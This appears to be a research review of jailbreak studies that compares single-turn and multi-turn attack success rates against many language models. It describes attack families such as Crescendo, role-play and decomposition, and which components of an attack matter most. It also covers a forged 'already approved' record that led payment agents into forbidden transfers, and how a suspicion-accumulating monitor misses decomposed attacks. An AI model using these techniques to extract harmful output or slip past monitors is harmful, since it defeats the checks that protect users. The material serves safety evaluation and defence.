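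The single-turn and multi-turn tests covered different topics. The single-turn prompts succeeded most often on hate speech (27.53% averaged over all the models), profanity (26.46%) and specialised advice (23.18%). The most successful template, which Cisco calls Imposter AI, reached 37.50%. In the multi-turn test, the success rate was highest for murder (61.33%), followed by categories labelled human exploitation, forest exploitation and branded content, and lowest for bomb threats (3.70%). The multi-turn ranking is rough because each topic had only 54 to 75 attacks. A model that swears on request but refuses to discuss murder could easily do worse on the single-turn test than on the multi-turn one.

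The attackers may also have differed in skill or method. If the Nova models are especially vulnerable to single-turn templates, and the conversational attackers seldom used those templates, the multi-turn rate would be lower.

Conley and Chang instead interpret the Nova results as reflecting two related abilities, refusing a single prompt and resisting a persistent attacker, which a model can have to different degrees. That may be true, but the experiment can't establish it because its two halves used different requests.

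The same problem affects the positive gaps. Each model's measured gap combines the effect of conversation with the effect of changing the requests and the attacker. The second effect must be large and negative for the Nova models. Its size is unknown for GPT-5.4, so the ninefold increase that Conley and Chang emphasise doesn't isolate the effect of conversation. Comparisons between models are firmer because all 15 faced the same two lists of requests. Conversational attacks worked far better on Gemini 3 Pro than on Claude Opus 4.5, whatever share of either model's gap comes from the change in requests.

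Conley and Chang recommend a manual review for any model whose single-turn and multi-turn rates differ by more than 15 points in either direction. The rule selects eight of the 15 models, but it isn't a good guide to danger. It selects Nova 2 Lite, which had the lowest multi-turn rate, and doesn't select any of the five Claude models, whose multi-turn rates are roughly four to seven times their single-turn rates.

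### Crescendo-style escalation had the lowest average

Conley and Chang sort the multi-turn attacks into five families:

- role-play, in which the attacker gives the model or themselves a persona
- ambiguity and misdirection, which hide the purpose of the request
- refusal reframing, which answers a refusal by presenting the request in a new way
- decomposition, which splits a request into pieces and reassembles the answers
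- crescendo-style escalation

Role-play had the highest average ASR across the 15 models, at 29.89%, and crescendo-style escalation had the lowest, at 20.04%. With roughly 1,400 attacks per family, a ten-point difference is unlikely to be chance. This doesn't fit well with the view that gradual escalation is the main reason conversations defeat safety training. Role-play doesn't need a conversation, since an attacker can set up a persona in one message. However, Cisco's label covers escalation in general, so the 20.04% doesn't measure Microsoft's automated Crescendo.

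The models also varied widely around the average. In each of the five attack families, success rates against the most and least vulnerable models differed by at least 79.51 percentage points. Crescendo-style attacks therefore succeeded at least about 80% of the time against at least one model. If each model faced the same number of attacks, the average success rate against the other 14 was at most about 16%. Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning off was vulnerable to all five families.

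Crescendo-style escalation still sometimes works on most closed models, but at a rate well below what Li and colleagues' human red-teamers achieved on small defended models in 2024.

### How precise the Cisco figures are

Conley and Chang attach an approximate 95% margin of error to each rate, using the standard formula for a proportion p measured on n trials:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With 2,006 single prompts, the margin never exceeds 2.11 points. For a multi-turn rate like GPT-5.4's, based on about 466 attacks, it is about 3.9 points. The formula assumes that attacks are independent, but those within one conversation share a history and probably tend to succeed or fail together.

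Survey statisticians handle such clusters by multiplying the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of attacks per conversation and ρ is the correlation between them. In the worst case ρ is 1, each conversation counts as a single trial, and the margin for GPT-5.4 grows from 3.9 to 8.6 points. Its multi-turn rate would then lie between 16% and 33%, still far above 2.74%. Some smaller differences are less certain. Opus 4.6's multi-turn rate is five points above Opus 4.5's, which is just outside the range of chance if attacks are independent but well inside it if they are strongly correlated.

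The judge is harder to assess because Conley and Chang took the success labels from Cisco's existing testing pipeline without rechecking them, and left the mix of human and automated review outside their study. If the judge wrongly flagged 1% of harmless replies, about 20 of Claude Opus 4.5's 44 single-turn failures would be errors. The true ratio between its single-turn and multi-turn failure rates could then be much higher or lower, depending on errors in the multi-turn test.

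The study also tested the models without the system prompts and content filters of finished products. Co-author Amy Chang told Help Net Security (*Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*) that guardrails "attenuate risk but do not eliminate it" and that the base model sets the floor for any product. The first claim is plausible, but the second is too strong because a classifier that blocks harmful answers can make a product safer than its underlying model.

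The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, tested finished products by asking four consumer chatbots for attack plans. Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* reports that all four refused at first, but each produced a plan in under 12 hours once investigators used jailbreaks that included crescendo sequences. The comparison is cleaner than Cisco's in that the investigators pursued the same goals before and after the refusals. But it covers only one scenario per chatbot, and some of the other techniques, such as encoding the request, work in a single message.

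Cisco has a commercial interest in the result. In its summary of the study, it concludes that security has to move outside the model, to monitoring and runtime filters, and says the findings inform its product AI Defense. This doesn't justify rejecting the numbers, and a company interested only in selling filters could have played down the Nova results. But Cisco goes beyond the data in calling multi-turn vulnerability "a structural property of the current frontier". All 15 models failed some multi-turn attacks, but all also failed some single prompts, and the Nova models failed more of those.

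### Open-weight models

Cisco's earlier paper *Death by a Thousand Prompts* made a similar comparison on eight open-weight models. It reports multi-turn success rates two to ten times as high as single-turn rates, and the highest multi-turn rate was 92.78%, against Mistral Large-2. If that range covers all eight models, Mistral Large-2 had a single-turn rate of at most 46%, and none of the models had a higher single-turn than multi-turn rate, unlike the Nova models.

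Cisco's claim that the same pattern holds for closed models is only partly right, since three of them reversed it and Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning on had a ratio of 1.8. Cisco also suggests that gaps tend to be wider for developers whose public statements emphasise capability and narrower for those who emphasise safety. It gives no measure of emphasis, and five developers are too few to test the idea, particularly as GPT-5.4 had the highest ratio and Amazon had negative gaps.

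The academic paper *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, August 2026) shows a starker contrast. The team ran six mid-sized open-weight models on their own workstation. They sent each model 100 jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources, including Reddit, GitHub and academic papers, and ran 1,000 conversations per model in which the attacker split the harmful goal over four turns.

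| Model | Single prompts that succeeded (of 100) | ASR over four turns |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-r1 32B | 0 | 75.7% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 0 | 34.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0 | 21.0% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 0 | 5.0% |
| Phi-4 14B | 24 | 56.1% |
| Granite 4.1 30B | 56 | 59.9% |

Four models refused every single-turn prompt, but one of them failed in three-quarters of multi-turn conversations. Granite's jailbreak rate hardly changed between the two tests, which Pratap and colleagues attribute to its already high single-turn rate.

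Pratap and colleagues warn that the two columns aren't directly comparable, because a monitoring program watched the multi-turn conversations while the single prompts went to models with no defence. The monitor probably made little difference to the rates, since it missed 88% of the successful jailbreaks and the ones it flagged still counted as successes.

The choice of single prompts is a bigger weakness. All or nearly all of them were already circulating, so developers may have seen them or similar ones, and the attackers didn't adapt them to the target. A score of zero out of 100 is also compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to 3.7%. DeepSeek-r1 may therefore be less resistant to new single prompts than its score suggests, and the real gap may be smaller than 75.7 points.

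### Whether simple filters close the gap

Pratap and colleagues ran these tests as part of an audit of six published wrappers, which are defences outside a model that act on its input. People who run a model on their own computer don't have a commercial service's moderation, so a wrapper may be their only extra protection. The audit is relevant to Cisco's advice to put security outside the model, although these wrappers are far simpler than the classifiers that companies like Anthropic use.

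The defences rely on assumptions about what an attack looks like. SmoothLLM scrambles a few characters in several copies of the prompt and takes a majority vote on the replies, which works if the attack is a string that fails when a few characters change. Erase-and-Check deletes stretches from the end of a prompt and runs a safety filter on what remains. Perplexity filtering flags text that is statistically unusual according to a language model. Two other defences rewrite or reconstruct the prompt to try to remove the harmful part.

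These assumptions suit the character strings that GCG adds to requests, but the 100 public prompts were fluent stories and role-plays with no such string to remove. The six models had a mean single-turn ASR of 13.33% with no defence, and between 10.66% and 16.00% with each of the five defences above. In 11 of the 30 combinations of model and defence, the defended model did worse than the undefended one. SmoothLLM raised Phi-4's rate from 24% to 38%, and Pratap and colleagues suspect that the scrambled characters made a borderline request look less like the ones the model had learned to refuse.

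The sixth defence is the monitor, which reads the conversation so far after every turn and decides whether to stop it. Its designers intended it for attacks that split a request into harmless-looking pieces. Pratap and colleagues gave it a classical statistical rule for accumulating suspicion:

G_i = max(0, G_{i−1} + ℓ_i), with G_0 = 0

The score ℓ_i is positive if turn i looks more like part of a harmful conversation than a harmless one, and negative if the reverse is true. If an attack raises ℓ over several turns, the total G grows until it passes a threshold and the monitor stops the conversation. In a decomposition attack, though, each question looks ordinary by itself, so ℓ stays around zero or below and G keeps returning to zero.

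The monitor raised an alarm in 306 of the 2,526 successful jailbreaks (12.1%), a slightly lower rate than in conversations that produced no jailbreak (15.1%). Its designers had reported a 93% success rate on their own benchmark, where the pieces of each request looked more suspicious. Their design left the accumulation rule open, so a different rule might do better. Still, the result shows that reading the whole conversation isn't enough if the scoring reacts mainly to suspicious individual messages.

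### Success on the first message of a multi-turn attack

*Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (Young, December 2025) reports some of the highest multi-turn success rates for recent models, but its figures show less about the gap between single-turn and multi-turn attacks than they appear to. Young tested ten models from eight developers with TEMPEST, an automated attack that runs several conversations with the target in parallel, drops those that are going badly, and picks from seven strategies based on how the target resists. Young allowed up to six branches of up to five turns for each of 100 harmful requests, and counted a request as broken if any reply got the maximum harm score.

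| Model | ASR per request | Average turns per request |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 100% | 1.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 100% | 1.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 99% | 1.6 |
| GLM-4.6 | 99% | 2.0 |
| Kimi K2 | 97% | 1.6 |
| Cogito 2.1 | 96% | 3.6 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 78% | 9.8 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 73% | 11.4 |
| MiniMax M2 | 55% | 22.7 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 42% | 17.2 |

Young did not run a single-turn test. The single-turn rates he gives for comparison come from older papers on older models, such as 17% for PAIR. But the number of turns each attack took provides part of the missing comparison. Mistral Large 3 complied with the first message on all 100 requests, so its single-turn rate against this attacker would also be 100%. Gemma 3 was nearly as vulnerable. TEMPEST succeeded against these models because its opening prompts were good, with little or no further conversation.

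Longer conversations played a larger role for the four most resistant models. But MiniMax M2's average of 22.7 turns is more than four times the limit for one branch, so the attack must often have gone through several conversations before it succeeded or stopped. Some of the attack's success came from these extra tries.

The judge probably inflated the success rates. Young used DeepSeek V3.1, one of the ten target models, to write the attacks and score the replies. He compared its verdicts on 500 conversations with those of Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, and the two agreed on 78.8%. DeepSeek flagged 74 conversations that Llama Guard considered safe and passed 32 that it considered unsafe, so Llama Guard would have reported about eight points fewer successes in that sample. Young argues that this bias strengthens his findings, but a judge that overcounts successes makes models look more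 vulnerable than they are. The bias is still too small to explain the difference between 42% and 100%.

Size didn't protect the models. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and the 675-billion-parameter Mistral Large 3 both failed on every request.

### Reasoning mode

Some models can work through a question in intermediate text before they answer, which is called reasoning or extended thinking. Users can sometimes switch it off. In both studies that include a suitable pair of versions with and without reasoning, the one with reasoning resisted multi-turn attacks far better.

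Conley and Chang tested Grok 4.1 Fast on identical prompts with reasoning off and on. Turning reasoning on lowered the multi-turn ASR from 88.30% to 43.47% and the single-turn ASR from 34.15% to 23.98%, which narrowed the gap between them from 54 points to 19. In Young's study, the ASR was 97% for Kimi K2 and 42% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Young suggests that reasoning helps a model recognise manipulative framing, but neither study tested why it lowers the ASR.

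The Grok comparison is better controlled than the Kimi one. Young treats the Kimi models as one model with thinking on and off, but Moonshot AI released them separately, so their training may also differ.

Reasoning alone doesn't make a model safe. DeepSeek-r1, a reasoning model, had the highest multi-turn jailbreak rate in Pratap and colleagues' test. Cogito 2.1, which Young lists as a reasoning model, failed on 96% of requests. The earlier research Young reviews is also mixed. One group found that reasoning models became safer with thinking disabled. Another built an attack, H-CoT, that hijacks the visible reasoning and cut refusal rates from 98% to below 2%. Young argues that reasoning helps against general conversational attacks but hurts against attacks aimed at the reasoning itself. This fits most of the results, but not DeepSeek-r1's, since the decomposition attack did not target its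 reasoning.

The 45-point change in multi-turn ASR from this one setting is larger than the gap between Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning on. A tester who compares last year's model in one mode with this year's model in another could easily mistake the effect of the setting for progress, or miss real progress.

### Sustained pressure on the newest models

Gray Swan, the company behind the CYGNET defence, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, in December 2026. The tracker's tests of safeguards against help with chemical and biological weapons cover 54 models. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them, which removes one of the doubts about Pratap and colleagues' public prompts.

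The tracker reports the chance that a safeguard breaks within one attempt. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the rate is 1.4% for chemical misuse and 2.9% for biological misuse. The corresponding rates are 2.3% and 3.3% for GPT-6.2 Sol, and 5.7% and 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon. These figures pool single-turn and multi-turn attacks, so they can't be used to compare the two.

iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, which draws on reporting by TechCrunch, adds that the chemical and biological safeguards weaken under sustained pressure. It gives no figure. The finding agrees with Cisco's in direction, but "sustained pressure" could mean more separate attempts as well as longer conversations, and the two would call for different defences.

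In one of Gray Swan's public red-teaming competitions, held from 16 to 27 November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models. They produced 157,308 breaks, or 2.8% of messages. Only 1,179 people, about a quarter, produced any breaks, and they averaged 133 each. The most resistant model, GPT-6.1 Terra, broke on 0.3% of attempts, and the least resistant, Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, on 11.4%.

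The competition counts each user message, rather than each request, as an attempt, so the 0.3% rate doesn't mean that GPT-6.1 Terra resisted determined attackers. If participants had spread their messages evenly over the models, 0.3% would amount to more than 600 successful jailbreaks.

### How general the gap is

Cisco's two studies and the audit by Pratap and colleagues give single-turn and multi-turn results for 29 models, counting the two modes of Grok 4.1 Fast separately. The multi-turn success rate was clearly higher for at least 23 of them, assuming Cisco's two-to-tenfold range covers all eight models in its earlier study. The two rates were about the same for Granite 4.1 and within 15 points of each other for GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.4 Nano, while the single-turn rate was higher for the three Nova models. Higher multi-turn rates are common among open and closed models from many developers,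 but differences between the single-turn and multi-turn tests make the size of the gap uncertain.

The gap between single-turn and multi-turn success rates tends to shrink when a model already fails on single prompts, because it can't be larger than 100 minus the single-turn rate. Mistral Large 3 is the extreme case, since its single-turn rate left no room for an increase. When the single-turn rate is low, the multi-turn rate can vary widely. OLMo-3.1 and DeepSeek-r1 both refused all 100 single prompts, but their multi-turn rates were 5.0% and 75.7%. Among the closed models with single-turn rates below 5%, the multi-turn rates ranged from 11% to 25%.

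## Experiments that isolate what extra turns contribute

Continuing a conversation gives an attacker more attempts, and each reply shows the attacker what to change. The earlier exchange also stays in the model's input, where it may make the next refusal less likely. Multi-turn studies often use their own judge and prompt-writing program, and either can raise the success rate independently of the extra turns. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 hold some of these factors fixed while varying others.

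### What retries can do alone

If each independent try on a request succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each try succeeds independently with probability p = 3%, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.97^10, or about 26%, in ten tries and about 78% in fifty. An attacker with no conversational skill could therefore make a 3% single-turn ASR look like a multi-turn ASR by resending the same prompt.

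The formula assumes that every request has the same chance of success. When the chances differ, the ASR after k tries is the average of 1 − (1 − p_i)^k over all requests i, and that can be much lower. These three hypothetical models all have a one-try ASR of 3%:

| Where the 3% comes from | One try | Ten tries | Fifty tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every request succeeds 3% of the time | 3% | 26% | 78% |
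| A tenth of requests succeed 30% of the time, the rest never | 3% | 10% | 10% |
| 3% of requests always succeed, the rest never | 3% | 3% | 3% |

For a given one-try success rate, retries help most when every request has the same chance of success, because the attacker wastes no tries on requests that would have succeeded anyway or never will. The simple formula therefore gives an upper limit, and in the bottom row retries add nothing.

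Real models can move between these rows when a tester changes a setting. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled repeated replies to 100 harmful prompts and estimated each prompt's chance of success on one try. The average hardly changed with temperature, except at the highest temperatures, but the chances differed far more from prompt to prompt as the temperature rose. Two tests with the same one-try ASR can therefore have very different ten-try rates.

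Attackers also rarely resend the same prompt, and a request that never succeeds with one wording may succeed with another.

*AutoAdv* (2025) shows how hard it is to tell afterwards whether extra turns helped an attack only by giving it more tries. Its automated attack succeeded 35% of the time with a single turn and 86% with five turns, and *AutoAdv* attributes the increase to gradual steering and the erosion of the model's defences. Five independent tries at 35% would succeed 88% of the time. That figure assumes every try has the same chance of success, so real retries would probably have done worse. The conversation may therefore have contributed something, but the two published rates are also consistent with it contributing nothing.

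### Five attacks under the same limits

Zhang and colleagues built MT-JailBench, published in May 2026, to find out how much of the reported success of multi-turn attacks comes from the conditions of each test. They ran five published attacks on the same 159 HarmBench behaviours:

- Crescendo, which escalates gradually and writes each message after reading the previous reply
- Chain of Attack, which plans a sequence of messages and keeps retrying or backtracking when the replies don't move closer to the goal
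- Foot-in-the-Door, which plans a series of requests that become steadily more harmful
- ActorBreaker, which approaches the subject through people or things connected with it and switches to another if one fails
- X-Teaming, which plans several strategies and restarts with a new one after a failure

The same open-weight model, Qwen-2.5-32B, generated the messages for all five attacks, so no attack benefited from a stronger model. Every conversation had at most five turns.

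The researchers tested each attack under two interaction limits, counting each message to the target and its reply as one interaction, including retries. Under the higher limit, each attack followed its original design and could use up to 50 interactions. The lower limit allowed ten, with at most three retries per turn and no restarts. Conversations were capped at five turns in both cases, so the extra 40 interactions allowed more retries and new conversations, but not longer ones.

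They also varied the judge's instructions, having GPT-4o score the replies under three sets taken from earlier attack papers. Two sets ask for a yes-or-no verdict, and the third asks for a harm score from 1 to 5. In the stricter test, an attack counted as successful only if GPT-4o judged it successful under all three.

The table gives the ASR per request, as a percentage, for the two OpenAI targets.

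| Target | Attack | 50 interactions, attack's own judge | 10 interactions, own judge | 50 interactions, three judges agree | 10 interactions, three judges agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Crescendo | 74.2 | 79.3 | 64.8 | 67.3 |
| GPT-4o | Chain of Attack | 92.5 | 80.5 | 49.1 | 44.7 |
| GPT-4o | ActorBreaker | 64.8 | 30.8 | 43.4 | 19.5 |
| GPT-4o | Foot-in-the-Door | 86.8 | 79.3 | 17.6 | 17.6 |
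| GPT-4o | X-Teaming | 87.9 | 71.7 | 72.6 | 59.8 |
| GPT-5 | Crescendo | 24.1 | 24.8 | 19.0 | 18.3 |
| GPT-5 | Chain of Attack | 81.1 | 45.9 | 20.8 | 11.3 |
| GPT-5 | ActorBreaker | 35.2 | 15.1 | 25.8 | 10.7 |
| GPT-5 | Foot-in-the-Door | 71.1 | 65.4 | 12.0 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5 | X-Teaming | 56.6 | 31.8 | 37.7 | 25.2 |

The smaller budget lowered the success rates of attacks that rely on restarting. On GPT-5, Chain of Attack fell from 81.1% to 45.9%, and ActorBreaker and X-Teaming fell by 20 and 25 points. Crescendo stayed near 24%, and on GPT-4o it succeeded on about eight more of the 159 requests with the smaller budget, probably by chance.

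Retries may still help Crescendo despite its stability. This version of the attack rewords a message that the target has refused but never starts a new conversation, so it has few ways to use a larger budget. When Zhang and colleagues ran Crescendo's message writer up to 15 times per request in a separate test, the success rate climbed over the first few runs. Some requests failed in all 15, which suggests that the chances of success differ between requests, as in the lower rows of the retry table.

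The choice of judge mattered even more for some attacks. On GPT-4o, Foot-in-the-Door's success rate fell from 86.8% to 17.6% when three judges had to agree. The higher figure was mainly due to the attack's own judge. Under the smaller budget, Foot-in-the-Door had less than half as many successes with the yes-or-no judge from the Chain of Attack paper as with its own. Zhang and colleagues suspect that a judge written for one attack overfits to it.

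Requiring all three judges to agree is a strict standard, since one mistaken judge can discard a real success. If each judge independently missed 10% of real successes, about 73% would remain. Crescendo's drop from 74.2% to 64.8% is small enough to come from such errors, but Foot-in-the-Door's drop is too large. The three judges also ran on the same model, so their errors probably overlapped and discarded fewer real successes than independent errors would.

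Applying both controls reversed much of the ranking. On GPT-5, Crescendo rose from last place to second, and Foot-in-the-Door fell from second place to last. The average ASR of the five attacks dropped from 53.6% to 14.6% on GPT-5 and from 81.2% to 41.8% on GPT-4o. So about half of the apparent success against GPT-4o, and nearly three-quarters against GPT-5, depended on generous budgets and lenient judges.

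MT-JailBench includes no single-turn attack, so these losses don't measure how much the gap between multi-turn and single-turn success shrinks. A stricter judge would lower single-turn rates too, and a single-turn attacker could also use ten interactions. The later payment-agent benchmark *APort Vault* cites MT-JailBench as having established that multi-turn attacks outperform single-turn ones, but MT-JailBench didn't test this.

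### Which part of an attack matters most

To find out why some attacks did better, Zhang and colleagues replaced one component of Crescendo at a time with the equivalent from another attack. They tested each variant on GPT-4o with up to 20 interactions. The components were the method of writing each message, the method of repairing a refused message, and the rules for deciding whether to continue, retry, restart or stop.

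The method of writing messages accounted for most of the variation in success rate. Crescendo's method worked best, and replacing it with another attack's lowered the rate substantially. The repair method and the decision rules had moderate effects.

Crescendo and X-Teaming, the two strongest attacks after the controls, write each message after reading the conversation so far. The other three plan their messages in advance and revise them only when something goes wrong. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the first approach makes better use of the target's replies. If so, the replies would help by giving the attacker information, as well as through any effect they have on the model. The comparison can't confirm this because the five methods also differ in the instructions and examples they give the attacking model.

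The researchers then combined Crescendo's message writing with X-Teaming's repair method and decision rules. The resulting attack, CrescendoX, outperformed both original methods on 19 of 21 models. The exceptions were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on which plain Crescendo did best. On GPT-5, CrescendoX succeeded on 38.7% of requests, against 25.2% for Crescendo and 32.7% for X-Teaming with the same budget. Multi-turn attacks can therefore exceed the low rates in the controlled comparison without a larger budget, by using the same budget more effectively.

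### Human conversations condensed into one prompt

If a model complies because of its own earlier replies, removing those replies and combining the attacker's messages into one prompt should weaken the attack. Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested this in *One-Shot is Enough* with MHJ, the dataset of successful human jailbreaks from the Scale AI experiment. They used fixed rules to combine the attacker's messages from each conversation into a single prompt in three formats, then sent the original conversation and the three condensed versions to four models.

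| Target | Original conversation | One prompt, range over three formats | Best of the three formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.5% | 68.2–85.8% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 88.5% | 83.2–88.6% | 95.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 67.0% | 59.2–63.1% | 70.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 80.1% | 86.8–88.8% | 95.9% |

A fair conclusion is that the condensed prompts and the conversations did about equally well. When each format is compared separately, the condensed prompt did better in six of the twelve comparisons and worse in the other six, and was ahead by less than two points on average. The paper emphasises the last column, in which the condensed prompts beat the conversations on every model, by up to 17.5 points, but that column gives the single-turn attacker three tries and the multi-turn attacker one.

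That result is still striking, since the usual view is that conversation makes these attacks work. However, it depends somewhat on the threshold for success. Ha and colleagues had GPT-4o score harm from 0 to 1 and counted 0.25 or higher as a success, a threshold they chose to match human verdicts. If only the maximum score counts, the condensed prompts did worse than the conversations in ten of the twelve comparisons. On GPT-4o mini, the conversations reached the maximum 31.7% of the time and the condensed versions between 15.6% and 22.9%. So a single prompt often got a harmful answer, but the conversation was more likely to get a complete one.

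The same caution applies to the paper's claim that condensed prompts are better at getting past a safety filter. Llama Guard 3 passed 66.1% of the original conversations as safe, but only 56.6% to 58.5% of the condensed prompts in any one format. The condensed prompts had a higher pass rate only when the researchers counted the best of the three formats.

The condensed prompts keep what the red-teamers learned from the model's replies, so the experiment doesn't show that a person could have written them without having the conversation first. Ha and colleagues found that some tactics weakened when condensed, particularly those that respond to a refusal.

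The multi-turn attacks were also at a disadvantage, because the MHJ conversations were recordings that couldn't adapt to the new models' replies. A human attacker talking to GPT-4o would presumably have had a success rate above 71.5%.

### How much of the history an attack needs

In *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons* (October 2026), Wei, Lee and Erichson studied a similar question without rewriting anything. They took successful automated attacks, deleted the attacker's earliest messages, and sent the rest unchanged in a new conversation, where the target wrote new replies. If the shorter conversation reached the same harm score as the original, within a small tolerance, the deleted messages weren't necessary for the attack to work again.

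They call the shortest final stretch of messages that recovers the original score the effective horizon, H. Dividing it by the number of messages j in the original attack gives the effective-horizon ratio:

EHR = H / j

A ratio of 1 means that the attack needs its whole conversation history. Wei and colleagues measured this ratio for two attacks, using 200 harmful requests and at most five turns. They tested X-Teaming against Llama 3.3 70B, and TROJail, which trains a small model to hold the attack conversations, against Llama 3.1 8B.

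The two-message attacks are the easiest to interpret, because their ratio can only be 0.5 or 1. The average was 0.73 for X-Teaming and 0.68 for TROJail, so about 54% and 64% of the successful two-message attacks, respectively, worked with the last message alone.

Longer attacks needed a smaller share of their history, though usually more than the last message. Attacks of three or more messages needed about 50% to 60% of it on average. In a larger run with 1,500 requests, 111 five-message X-Teaming attacks succeeded. They needed 51% of their history on average, typically the last two or three messages, so most of them couldn't have worked as a single prompt without rewriting.

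The method probably makes attacks look slightly more compressible than they are. The researchers test a final stretch of every possible length and keep the shortest that works, so a lucky reply at any length can shorten the measured horizon. They acknowledge that repeated replays would give more robust estimates. They also rightly stress that discovering an attack may have required messages that aren't needed to repeat it.

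A follow-up experiment suggests that a long history can hinder the attacker. Wei and colleagues took X-Teaming attacks that had failed after five turns and gave them five more. Continuing from the complete conversation raised the success rate by an average of 8.8 points across six models. Returning to the most promising point and keeping only the history needed to reproduce it raised the rate by 17.4 points. On GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the newer targets, the success rate was 22.0% with the complete history and 33.9% with the shortened one.

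If long conversations steadily weakened a model's resistance, the complete history should have been the better starting point. However, part of the improvement may have come from extra tries, since finding the shorter history requires sending more messages to the target. The researchers don't present the method as a way to save queries.

### A payment test in which one category made the difference

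*APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) tested whether an AI agent sent simulated money to a recipient that its rules didn't allow. Unlike experiments on chatbots, this doesn't depend on someone's view of whether a reply is harmful. The attacks came from a public competition with a $6,500 prize pool, in which people tried to talk a payment agent into breaking its rules. In September 2026, Uchibeke replayed 4,371 of these attacks against 14 models. Each attack ran both with only the attacker's final message and with the full sequence of messages.

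At the three levels where the rules allowed some recipients and forbade others, the unprotected models made 10 forbidden transfers in about 39,300 single-message tests and 130 in about 37,500 multi-turn tests. The overall rates, 0.03% and 0.35%, differ by a factor of about 14. Almost all of the difference came from one category:

| Attack category | Forbidden transfers, final message only | Forbidden transfers, full sequence |
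|---|---|---|
| Injected structured data | 1 of 2,184 | 112 of 2,183 |
| The other eight categories together | 9 of 37,140 | 18 of 35,335 |

In the first category, 111 of the 112 successes came from attacks whose messages included a forged record suggesting that a check had already approved the recipient. These 103 attempts came from only eight sessions of the competition, and they succeeded at least once against seven of the 14 models. In the other eight categories, the multi-turn success rate was about twice the single-turn rate, but with 9 and 18 successes that difference could easily be chance.

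The conversation history mattered to the forged-record attacks because it supplied false evidence. The model had apparently accepted that a check had taken place; it wasn't gradually becoming more cooperative. A single-message test drops everything before the final message, so it can't measure attacks that rely on evidence planted earlier.

Uchibeke warns against generalising from one domain. The effective sample is also much smaller than the number of tests, because nearly half of the 140 forbidden transfers came from a single session. The single-message form was a weak attack, since the end of a conversation often makes little sense by itself. That should have favoured the multi-turn form in every category, so the small difference in the other eight is more notable. Uchibeke's company makes the payment check that the benchmark mainly tested, but the finding about turns doesn't benefit its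 product.

Average gaps for other kinds of harm could hide the same pattern. If a few similar attacks produce most of a multi-turn advantage, a developer might remove that advantage by fixing one weakness.

### Success on the first message

*ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) recorded a harm score after every message, so the same conversations give both a single-turn and a multi-turn success rate. In March 2026, the study tested Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 on five harmful objectives each, with up to ten rounds per conversation. A reply counted as a jailbreak if at least two of three judge models scored it 4 or 5 out of 5.

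Three of the 15 conversations succeeded on the first message (20%), and four had succeeded by the end (27%). In the fourth, GPT-5.2 refused the opening request and then complied when the attacker presented it differently. Scores in the remaining conversations varied in the early rounds and then settled towards refusal, so they didn't show models gradually giving way.

Fifteen conversations are too few to estimate a gap. The jailbreak succeeded in four of them, so the 95% confidence range for the overall success rate is about 8% to 55%. Owiredu-Ashley had planned 6,000 conversations but couldn't afford them, and ran each combination of model and objective only once.

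The attacker was also poorly suited to long conversations. Owiredu-Ashley had trained it on single-turn examples, and in earlier trials of up to 30 turns it drifted from its objective after about 15 and began thanking the target for its insights. A ten-round limit and stricter instructions reduced the problem, but the attacker still refused to write its message three times, always against Gemini. Failures in later rounds may therefore reflect a weak attacker rather than a robust target. The first-round successes are better evidence, and they fit Young's TEMPEST results, in which some attacks also succeeded on the first turn.

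### How much of the gap is left

Two studies compared single prompts with conversations while controlling the number of attempts, and both found that conversation still helped. *MultiBreak* (2026) took the harmful goals from its own multi-turn conversations, had a program called ADV-LLM write single-turn attacks for the same goals, and allowed one attempt at each. The conversations succeeded more often. The goals and number of attempts were the same, but the attacks had different authors, and ADV-LLM may write weaker ones. *MultiBreak* also reports gains in the categories where single prompts had done worst. This is weaker evidence because categories chosen for their low scores tend to score higher on any second test.

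In *SoK*, a systematic review with its own experiments, Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026) gave comparison attacks matching increases in the number of queries and the length of the context. They found evidence that success depended more on how deliberately the attacker organised the harmful goal across turns than on either of these. This is the most direct evidence that extra turns do more than provide extra tries, but it applies only to attacks that follow a single line of conversation. *SoK* analyses attacks that branch or spread over several sessions only in theory. Retries may also still matter a good deal, even if organisation matters more.

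These results don't give a reliable number for the remaining gap on a frontier model, but the GPT-5 results allow a rough range. X-Teaming, the strongest of the five attacks under both of Zhang and colleagues' controls, succeeded on 25.2% of requests within ten interactions. Suppose a single-turn prompt succeeds on 3% of requests, roughly what Cisco found for several Claude and GPT models. At least one of ten such prompts would then succeed on between 3% and 26% of requests, depending on how evenly the chance of success is spread across requests. On those assumptions, conversation adds between zero and about 22 percentage points. The true figure is probably above zero, since some requests fail on every retry.

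Retries can't explain Cisco's own gaps in this way, because Cisco counted individual attacks rather than whole conversations.

The remaining advantage seems to come more from what the attacker learns than from the model's resistance weakening as the conversation goes on. The condensed MHJ prompts worked about as often as the original conversations, and many automated attacks still worked with half of their messages removed. If this explanation is right, a single-turn attacker who reads each reply and rewrites the prompt, as PAIR does, should achieve much of the multi-turn advantage with the same number of queries. Zhang and colleagues didn't include such an attacker, and adding one to their test would be the simplest way to check.

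## Changes from one model release to the next

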